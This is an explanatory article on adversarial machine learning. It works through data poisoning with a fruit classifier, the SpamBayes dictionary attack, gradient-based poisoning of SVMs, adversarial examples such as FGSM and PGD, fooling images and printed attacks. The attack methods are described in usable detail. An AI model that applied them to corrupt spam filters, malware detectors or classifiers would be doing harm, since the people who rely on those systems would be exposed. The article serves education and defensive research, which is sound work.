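# Data poisoning, adversarial inputs and the limits of the categories that classifiers learn

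## How a classifier learns a category and where bad data can enter

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each new input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "junk mail" and "wanted mail" or "stop sign" and "speed limit sign". People can make it fail by feeding it bad data, either before training or once it is in use. In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training examples so that the resulting program behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the trained classifier puts it in the wrong category. Spammers have done this by padding junk mail with innocent words, and researchers by altering photographs too slightly for people to notice. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

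### From pixels to a score

*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from a Stanford course on computer vision (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), begins by contrasting sorting a list of numbers, for which a programmer can write out every step, with recognising a cat, for which there is no obvious way to do so. A computer stores a colour photograph as whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel, and all of the pixels change when the camera moves. So people collect images, label each one, and let a training procedure find a rule that fits the labels, instead of writing the rules themselves.

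CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, has ten categories, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 pixels by 32 and is stored as 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It does this with different weights for each category and chooses the category with the highest score, so whether its answer is right depends on the weights. Li and colleagues give the example of an imaginary four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, so the classifier answers "dog".

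A feature is a property of the input that a classifier uses in this way. Here the features are raw pixel values. They can also be properties that a person chose, such as how often a word occurs in an email, or properties that the program computes on the way to its answer. A neural network computes its own features using many linear layers with simple non-linear operations between them, and training sets the weights of all the layers together.

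Most image classifiers turn scores into confidences with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 13%, 87% and 0.1%. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The usual choice with softmax is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the labelled category, averaged over the training examples. If a photograph's label names the 13% category, the loss for that photograph is about 2.0, and if it names the 87% category, the loss is about 0.14. The label is the only standard of correctness in this calculation, even when it doesn't match what the photograph shows.

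Training lowers the loss by using its gradient, the list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The course's next lecture, *Regularization and Optimization* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), estimates a few slopes by changing one weight at a time and recomputing the loss. Raising one weight from 0.34 to 0.3401 lowers the loss from 1.25347 to 1.25322, a slope of −2.5, so that weight should go up. Another weight has a slope of +0.6 and should go down. In practice, all the slopes are computed at once using calculus. The procedure moves every weight a small step against its slope, takes a fresh batch of perhaps 32 to 128 examples, and repeats. In the lecture, picking weights at random and keeping the best set gets 15.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. The best trained classifiers get about 99.7%.

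Those percentages come from the test set, a group of images not used in training. Success on the training set can be worthless, because a program that memorises every training image and copies the label of the nearest one makes no mistakes there. Careful practitioners also hold back a separate validation set for tuning their design, and run the test set only once, at the end.

### One wrong label, worked through

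Suppose a classifier has to tell apples from cherries by two features, width in centimetres and greenness on a scale from 0 to 10. The training set holds three cherries, with (width, greenness) of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and three apples at (5, 7), (6, 6) and (7, 5). Apples have the target score +1 and cherries −1. For the loss, take the sum of squared differences between score and target. This "least squares" loss is convenient because the best weights follow from a formula, with no gradient steps. Ayeni (2018), in *Making ordinary least squares linear classifiers more robust*, writes it as

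w = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ t x)

where x is the list of an example's features with a 1 placed in front (for the constant), t is its target, and the sums run over the training examples. The six fruits give

score = 0.25 × width + 0.25 × greenness − 2

A positive score means apple, and a negative score means cherry. All six training fruits get exactly their target scores, so the loss is zero. The decision boundary is where the score is zero, which here is the line width + greenness = 8. A new fruit, 7 cm wide with greenness 4, scores 1.75 + 1 − 2 = 0.75, so the classifier labels it an apple.

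Now a seventh training example arrives: 14 cm wide, greenness 6, labelled "cherry". A person would see an enormous apple with the wrong label. The old weights give it +3 where the label demands −1, an error of 4, or 16 when squared. The formula finds a cheaper compromise, with a total squared error of 2.4:

score = −0.125 × width + 0.475 × greenness − 1.5

The weight on width has changed sign, so being wide now counts as evidence for a cherry. The boundary used to slope downwards (greenness = 8 − width) and now slopes upwards (greenness ≈ 3.16 + 0.26 × width). At a width of 7 cm, a fruit used to need a greenness above 1 to count as an apple, and now needs one above about 5. The earlier new fruit, which is 7 cm wide, now scores −0.48 and is classified as a cherry.

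The table gives the scores of that fruit and three others, none of them in the training set. The last column shows the results when the mislabeled fruit is instead an extra apple of ordinary size, at (6, 6).

| Test fruit (width, greenness) | True category | Original score | After a 14 cm apple labelled "cherry" | After a 6 cm apple labelled "cherry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | apple | 0.75 | **−0.48** | 0.31 |
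| (6, 7) | apple | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| (2, 1) | cherry | −1.25 | −1.28 | −1.19 |
| (3, 3) | cherry | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.63 |

One wrong label among seven flips an answer only in the case where the mislabelled point is farther away. Ayeni derives the general pattern, in which outliers shift the boundary more as their number and distance increase. The outliers in that derivation are correctly labelled, but they still do harm because squared error penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. If the 14 cm apple were labelled "apple", the score of the fruit at (7, 4) would still drop from 0.75 to 0.14.

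Least squares is unusually sensitive to distant points. A softmax loss is close to zero for a correctly labelled point far from the boundary, though it is still large for a mislabelled one. Ayeni's remedy is to divide each input by its length, which removes the extra influence of distant points. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with no outliers added, this lowered accuracy slightly, from 85.77% to 85.41%.

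### Where the bad data goes in

The attack with the 14 cm apple works through the label of a training example. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses the term "label-flip" for attacks that change only labels. If somebody checks the labels by hand, an attacker can use clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct and alters the content of the examples so slightly that the checker still agrees with every label.

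The last place bad data can enter is the input at the time of use, which an attacker can change without access to training. With the original weights, the apple at (7, 4) scores 0.75, and each unit removed from either feature lowers the score by 0.25. If an attacker reduces both features by 1.6, the fruit moves to (5.4, 2.4) and scores −0.05, so the classifier labels it a cherry. The altered fruit is an adversarial example. The largest change the attacker may make to any one feature is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is 1.6 here. Like training, this attack uses a gradient, but it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

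*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a set of definitions published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also draws its main distinction between attacks on the training stage and attacks on a deployed model. Poisoning changes the model, so its effects reach everyone who uses the model until someone retrains it on better data. An adversarial example changes one input and doesn't affect how the model classifies others. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model responds to a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and later presents inputs that contain it.

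The same wrong label produces the same weights whether a tired worker or a saboteur typed it. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless leave accidental flaws out of their subject, and there is a good reason to treat the two separately. Random errors tend to affect common examples. Most apples are about 6 cm wide, so a random error will probably mislabel one of those and do little damage, whereas a saboteur would choose the 14 cm apple. A classifier that tolerates many random errors may therefore fail after a few chosen ones, so evidence that it withstands one kind does not show that it withstands the other.

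Attackers also differ in how many errors they want to cause. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the error rate on all inputs until the classifier is useless. Targeted poisoning aims at one input or a handful, and is harder to notice because the classifier still gets the other inputs right and its test results look normal. The mislabelled 14 cm apple is a modest success as an indiscriminate attack, since one test fruit in four is now misclassified, but a complete success if the aim was to get the fruit at (7, 4) sold as a cherry. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* separately distinguishes attacks that need a particular wrong category from those that accept any. The two are the same when there are only two categories, but with ten, forcing a chosen error is generally harder than causing any error.

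### What the attacker knows, and how to measure the damage

Computing the 1.6 above required knowing the model's weights. An attack that assumes full knowledge of the model and its training data is called a white-box attack. That assumption is often unrealistic, but researchers use it to test defences against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between a gray-box attack, such as one where the attacker knows how a network is built but not its weights.

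Keeping a model secret does not fully protect it, because an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and then try the result on the real target. Such attacks often transfer, meaning that they also work on the real target. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, most black-box poisoning relies on this. The survey also distinguishes attackers by whether they know in advance which inputs the model will have to classify, a distinction that earlier work had left implicit. An attack built around one photograph of a dog should not be expected to work on other photographs of dogs.

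Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs a model classifies correctly. The original fruit classifier gets all four test fruits right, so its clean accuracy is 100%. Poisoning lowers it to 75%. Robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly when an attacker may alter each input within a given budget. At ε = 1.6, an attacker can shift any score of the original classifier by 0.8, which is enough to change the classification of the fruits at (7, 4) and (3, 3) but not the other two, so robust accuracy is 50%. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended wrong output. It depends on what the attacker tries, so someone who attacked only the fruit at (7, 4) could truthfully report 100%.

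The worst possible alteration can be calculated for a linear classifier, but for a neural network experimenters normally have to search for it and may not find it. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of this research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) warn that weak attacks make success rates look too low, and that robust accuracy holds only for the type and size of alteration tested. They ask researchers to report clean and robust accuracy together, under equal budgets.

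The budget is a rough measure because pixel distance matches human judgement poorly. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance, but the shifted copy looks like the same picture to a person.

Clean accuracy can also mislead when there is no attacker. The original fruit classifier gives a red apple, 6 cm wide with greenness 1, a score of −0.25 and so labels it a cherry, even though nobody poisoned the training set or tampered with the fruit. The classifier had learned the rule "width plus greenness above 8", which agrees with the word "apple" on every fruit in the training and test sets, but neither set contained a red apple. A photograph classifier that scores 99.7% has been tested on far more images, but they come from the same collection as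 its training images. Its success on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't show whether it has learned the category that people meant or something else that usually accompanies it.

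## Spam filters and the first theory of corrupted examples, 1988–2012

In the fruit example, a wrong label did little harm on an ordinary apple and much more on a huge one. Learning theorists worked out how much more harm chosen errors can do than random ones in the late 1980s, about fifteen years before researchers began publishing attacks on spam filters.

### Random errors

In *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird imagined a customs official who spends a while searching every traveller and then has to write a rule for recognising smugglers on sight. The official sometimes overlooks hidden goods or blames an innocent person. These mistakes happen with probability η, independently for each traveller. The official wants to be 98% sure that the rule will be wrong about no more than 20% of travellers. Learning theorists write this tolerated error as ε, the same symbol used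 for the unrelated perturbation budget.

With perfect records, the official could throw out any rule that contradicts a single record. With faulty records this might throw out the true rule, so Angluin and Laird's official picks the rule with the fewest contradictions. Take a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers. It contradicts a record when the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the other way round, so its rate of contradictions is

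d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The true rule has d = 0 and contradicts the records at rate η. As long as η is below one half, every other rule contradicts more of them. At η = 0.4, the true rule contradicts 40% of the records, and a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers contradicts 44%.

A narrow gap takes more records to detect. For N candidate rules and an allowed failure probability δ, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient number of records as

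m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives 576 records if there are no errors, 900 if η is 0.1, and about 14,400, or 25 times as many as without errors, if η is 0.4. At η = 0.5 each label is as likely to be wrong as right, and no number of records is enough. The official doesn't need to know η in advance. Angluin and Laird describe a procedure that guesses an upper limit for η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, stopping when the share of records that the best rule contradicts is clearly below the guess.

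Finding the rule with the fewest contradictions can take an impractical amount of computing, even for very simple kinds of rule, although Angluin and Laird found a fast method for one useful family. The result also requires errors to affect all kinds of example equally. In their counterexample, translated to the customs hall, every traveller is a smuggler. The official gets 60% of the first kind of traveller wrong, who make up 10% of the total, and 48% of the second kind, who make up the rest. Overall, 49.2% of the records are wrong, which is still below half, and the true rule contradicts all of these. The false rule "only the second kind are smugglers" contradicts 47.2% of the records, so it fits them better than the true rule does.

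### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a much harsher case, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1985. With probability β, an adversary can replace a training example and its label with anything. The adversary knows the true rule and can see the learning algorithm's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can reliably achieve an error below ε unless β is less than ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, β must be below 4.8%.

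The argument is short. Suppose invoices make up 5% of someone's mail, and two possible filters agree about everything except whether invoices are junk. In fact this person wants them. A training set of 1,050 messages holds 1,000 genuine ones, among them 50 invoices labelled "wanted". The adversary supplies the other 50, all of them invoices labelled "junk". If the person had hated invoices, the adversary would have supplied 50 labelled "wanted", and the training set would have looked exactly the same. The algorithm can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 5%. In general, two rules that differ on a share ε of the inputs become indistinguishable when the adversary's share equals the genuine examples of the disputed kind:

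β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε)

An adversary with a larger share can behave honestly some of the time. More data doesn't help, because the two piles of invoices grow at the same rate.

Much of this power comes from choosing the message. Diochnos also considers an adversary who gets turns at random and can choose only the label of the example that comes up. He shows that picking the rule with the fewest contradictions then needs no more data than under random noise. Such an adversary could mislabel only about 5% of the invoices, and the correct labels on the other 95% would outweigh them.

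The limit assumes a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that tosses a coin for each invoice would be wrong about 2.5% of the mail whether or not the invoices were spam, though a person who wanted their invoices would still lose half of them. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomising can halve the worst-case error in general, to ½ × β/(1 − β), and that an algorithm can achieve this with a reasonable amount of data. This settled a question open since 1999.

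In poisoning, the attacker often chooses which examples to corrupt instead of having them selected at random. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this choice makes almost no difference to what fast algorithms can achieve if they have to work for every possible distribution of inputs. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the choice can make an arbitrarily large difference, given a standard assumption from cryptography. A spammer seems closer to the weaker adversary, who corrupts randomly selected examples, because spammers can add messages to a training set but usually can't delete or rewrite the recipient's other mail.

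### Padding spam with innocent words

Most spam filters of the early 2000s were "Bayesian". They counted how often each word occurred in junk and in wanted mail, and combined the evidence from the words in a new message as if the words were independent. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. People called this "Bayesian poisoning", although most of it attacked filters that were already trained and did not depend on changing the training data.

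In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested two ways of getting spam past a filter by adding words to it. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 padded messages to one user, each containing a remote image that signalled back if the message arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This revealed a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. However, few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one person, and the sender gets no feedback if the user's email program doesn't load remote images.

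Other tests gave conflicting results about which words help spam get past a filter. Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu reported in 2004 that adding 50 common English words was enough to get a message past SpamBayes, a popular free filter, but not past another filter, CRM114. Critics objected that their test messages had almost no header information, which real filters rely on heavily. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that random and common words did not work against a simple Bayesian filter, but that "good words", which are more frequent in wanted mail than in spam, did work. This makes sense, because a word equally common in both kinds of mail is no evidence either way. Lowd and Meek also found that retraining the filter defeated all of their attacks, even when the new training data included the padded messages.

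In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game and worked out the classifier's best reply to an attacker who also plays as well as possible. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether they influence the training data ("causative") or only probe the finished classifier ("exploratory"), whether they let bad items through ("integrity") or block good ones ("availability"), and whether they are targeted or indiscriminate. Adding good words to spam is an exploratory integrity attack. Spam researchers had mostly neglected the causative availability attack, which tampers with training to make the filter block wanted mail.

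### The dictionary attack

In 2008 several of the same researchers tried this on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, assumes an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail it receives. The attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary words, which the organisation correctly labels as spam. Retraining, which Lowd and Meek had proposed as a remedy, then teaches the filter that ordinary words are signs of spam.

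SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of wanted mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of wanted mail containing it)

Suppose the training set has 1,000 spam and 1,000 wanted messages, and a word occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 100 of the wanted ones. Its score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.1), or about 0.02. Adding 20 attack messages that contain the word raises its count to 22 of 1,020 spam messages and its score to about 0.18. Adding 100 instead raises its count to 102 of 1,100 and its score to about 0.48. The table compares this word with a rarer one, such as the name of a client, and with a word the attacker left out.

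| Word | No attack | 20 attack messages | 100 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 spam and 100 wanted messages | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| In 0 spam and 5 wanted messages | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| In 2 spam and 100 wanted messages, but not in the attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

SpamBayes adjusts these raw scores by pulling those of rare words partway towards a preset value, because a few sightings are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into one score for the whole message, ignoring any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. So 100 attack messages stop the common word from counting as a sign of wanted mail, but don't make it a sign of spam. The attack affects the rare word much more. Twenty messages, only 1% of this training set, are enough to make the client's name strong evidence of spam.

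Changing one word's score doesn't affect another's, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack message would therefore contain every word that might occur in the victim's mail. Nelson and colleagues approximated it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and also with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. They drew their ordinary mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the email archive of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 of these, half of them spam, and repeated the test ten times, holding back a different part of the data each time.

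With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of wanted mail. That includes mail marked "unsure", the SpamBayes category for scores between 0.15 and 0.9. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at this error rate. The dictionary version did less damage, presumably because its word list was less similar to the vocabulary people use in email.

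The 1% figure somewhat understates the scale of the attack, because the messages are enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An administrator who looked at message lengths would have spotted them. Even so, the damage is far greater than theory requires. By Kearns and Li's argument, an adversary with a 1% share makes an error of only about 1% unavoidable, whereas losing 36% of wanted mail means an error of about 18% in a mailbox that is half spam. The two settings don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes counts words and was not inherent in learning from tainted data.

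A "focused" version of the attack targets one future message. A contractor who wants to keep a client from seeing a rival's bid might send the client spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages, with a training set of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32%.

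They also tried two defences. One, called Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter on 20 messages with and without each suspect message, and compares the errors on 50 other messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of wanted messages correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cut-off caught all of the attack messages and no others. The test was small, with 120 ordinary spam messages. The method did not work against the focused attack, which targets a message that hasn't arrived yet and so has little effect on the mail available for checking. The other defence adjusted the filter's cut-off scores after each training. It kept wanted mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled nearly all spam "unsure".

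### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

The dictionary attack is easy to design because the words don't interact. In most classifiers, every training example can affect every weight, so the most harmful example isn't obvious. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced a way to calculate one. A support vector machine, or SVM, is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two categories, with a penalty for training examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Correctly classified examples well outside the margin don't affect the boundary.

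The attacker adds one example, with features x and a fixed wrong label, and wants the trained SVM to do as badly as possible on a separate validation set. This is one optimisation problem inside another:

- outer problem: choose x to maximise the validation loss of the weights w*
- inner problem: w* are the weights that minimise the training loss on the original examples plus the poison

Researchers call such a nested problem bilevel. The attacker controls only x, but the damage depends on w*, which changes whenever x does. Even in the fruit example, each new position for the mislabelled apple required retraining the classifier. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so testing a small change to each pixel separately would take 784 rounds of training for a single step.

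Biggio and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that, in a trained SVM, the examples on the edge of the margin have scores of exactly +1 or −1. If the poison changes very slightly, the weights must change in a way that keeps those scores the same. This requirement gives a set of linear equations, and solving them gives the rate at which the weights change with each pixel of the poison. Combining these rates with the effect of the weights on the validation loss gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the poison.

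The attack copies a real example and flips its label. It then moves the copy a small step in the direction that raises the validation loss, retrains the SVM, and repeats these two steps until the loss barely rises. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same examples stay on the edge of the margin. The method can stop at a local maximum, where the damage is greater than at nearby points but may not be the greatest possible. In two-dimensional tests, where the researchers could map the damage at every position, it found good local maxima.

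They then trained SVMs to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images, 500 validation images and roughly 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an image that had only its label flipped, which did much less harm than the finished poison. The attack changed the images in recognisable ways, straightening the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" and making the bottom of a 9 labelled "8" rounder. In further tests the error kept rising as the researchers added more poisoned images, though results varied a lot from run to run. One image in 101 has far more influence than one in a million would, so these results are weak evidence about large datasets.

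The attack is also white-box, although Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker could substitute similar data for the real training set. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), identifies classifiers that retrain on data gathered during use as possible targets, especially when people don't label all of that data. The attack is harder when people do label it, because the method needs a 7 to be labelled "1", and a spammer can send any message but can't choose how the recipient labels it. The spammer also has to produce an actual email, and Biggio and colleagues left open how to turn the harmful feature values that the method calculates into one.

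## Small perturbations and meaningless images that fool classifiers, 2013 onwards

An attack on a finished classifier needs no retraining, unlike the 2012 poisoning attack on support vector machines. Two groups published gradient attacks of this kind in 2013, one mainly on detectors of malicious PDF files and the other on image-recognition networks.

### Two discoveries in 2013

The PDF attack comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published at a conference in 2013 and online in 2017. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can break it, but adding one is easy, so the attacker in these tests could only raise the counts. With the detector set to block 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear SVM. An attacker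 who didn't know the weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target detector.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, but only because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked on neural networks too. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, this was the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors were vulnerable at the time of use.

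Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that image classifiers can mislabel images after changes too small for a person to see. They searched for the smallest alteration that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. One network they tested was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, whose training set had 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich", and gave the same label to several other altered photographs that looked unchanged.

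This surprised people, who expected a classifier that was right about thousands of new photographs to be right about an image almost identical to one of them. Random noise had not revealed the weakness either. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with changes chosen to fool it, while random noise about 16 times as strong left roughly half of the digits correctly classified.

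Images made to fool one network could also fool another. When the researchers trained a second network on a different half of the digits, it misclassified 5.9% of the images made to fool the first. After they enlarged the alterations by about 60%, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

### How small changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If an attacker adds a change ηᵢ to each input value xᵢ, the new score is

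Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + ηᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢηᵢ

Suppose no ηᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction. The attacker raises the score most by moving every value the full distance ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, then

η = ε × sign(w), and the score rises by ε × m × n

A common input size for a classifier is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 values. In this example, every weight has size 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically about √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 0.015. The matched change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far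 as a typical random change of the same size.

A shift of 5.9 is enough to reverse a confident answer. If a classifier has two categories and the right one leads by 5 points, softmax gives the right category a confidence of 99.3%. After the attack, that category trails by 0.9 points and its confidence is 29%.

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss may be close to a straight slope. The attacker can therefore use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL, in place of the weights:

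x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow search. In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after each pixel value is changed by 0.007.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see changes that large but can still read the digits. A linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, while a neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors.

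The success of such a crude method is good evidence that networks are linear enough for small changes to add up, but it doesn't show that linearity is the whole cause. In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected that the ordinary score is also a sum over all the pixels, so it can grow with image size as fast as the attacker's contribution. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by tracing a network's output along the line from an image to its altered copy. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the network was more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. Later researchers proposed other explanations, some involving the features that networks learn.

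### Repeated steps and transfer

If the slope changes along the way, an attacker does better to take small steps and recalculate the slope after each one. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, each round moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The "projection" keeps each value within the budget. For example, if a value that started at 100 would go above 108 or below 92, the method sets it to that limit. Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack had the same structure, with a limit on the total number of added keywords.

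PGD can still stop at a local maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that attacks using only gradients would rarely find alterations with much higher loss than those PGD finds. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that use other information, and there could be rare alterations with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks don't find.

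An attacker who can't calculate the target's gradient can rely on transfer, which means using inputs made to fool another model. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on similar data share weaknesses because they all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested a simple softmax classifier on adversarial digits made with a deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a third, much less linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. Transfer is usually weaker than a direct attack, though. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 64% of images correctly under transferred attacks and 46% under direct ones.

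### Confident labels for meaningless images

An attacker can fool a classifier without starting from a real photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images using a program that altered them at random, submitted them to a classifier, and kept the image that received the highest confidence for each category to alter in the next round. On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced patterns like television static that the classifier labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

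The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. When the program changed pixels independently, the classifier's median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 categories reached at least 99%. The researchers then used a method that draws regular shapes and repeated patterns, and the median rose to 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. The classifier's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%.

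The patterns often contained some features of the category. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Removing some copies of a repeated element usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this to suggest that the network responds to small and medium-sized details more than to the overall structure of an object. A few distinctive details may be enough for a classifier to tell starfish from the 999 other categories.

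Goodfellow and colleagues found that images did not even have to be bred to fool a network trained on MNIST. They generated 10,000 images of random noise, and a standard network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence. Softmax confidences must add up to 100% across the ten digits, and there is no option for "none of these". The network could have spread its confidence evenly over the digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary, even in regions with no training examples.

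Adding a "fooling image" category helped in some cases. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the MNIST network 15 times on its own fooling images, and an evolutionary algorithm still found new ones. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence of new patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same method also went into the new category, so the network had partly learned to detect the drawing method.

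The researchers submitted some of the patterns to a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of entries. The jury accepted them and gave them an award, and the university's art museum displayed them. Other artists have since used similar methods. Around 2018 the New Zealand artist Tom White made prints of a few bold lines and shapes, using a program that adjusted each drawing until several classifiers labelled it as, for example, an electric fan. White reported that some classifiers not used in the design also gave the prints the intended label. The prints look abstract to people, though many resemble the object once the viewer reads the title.

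For *Adversarially Evolved Hallucinations* (2017), the American artist Trevor Paglen collected training images on themes such as omens and monsters. One network learned to recognise these images while a second learned to produce pictures that the first would classify as matching those themes, and Paglen selected prints from the results. Because the two networks trained together, the pictures don't show how a finished classifier handles unfamiliar input. White's prints come closer to testing this, since other people can photograph them and run the photographs through any classifier they choose.

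### Stickers, road signs and a turtle

An attacker who alters a digital file controls every pixel, but a camera adds blur, glare and changes of angle. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. When they let each pixel value change by up to 16/255 of its range, the largest limit they tested, about two thirds of the images made by the fast gradient sign method still fooled the classifier. Images made with repeated small steps were less likely to still fool it, because printing and photographing them more easily destroyed their subtler changes.

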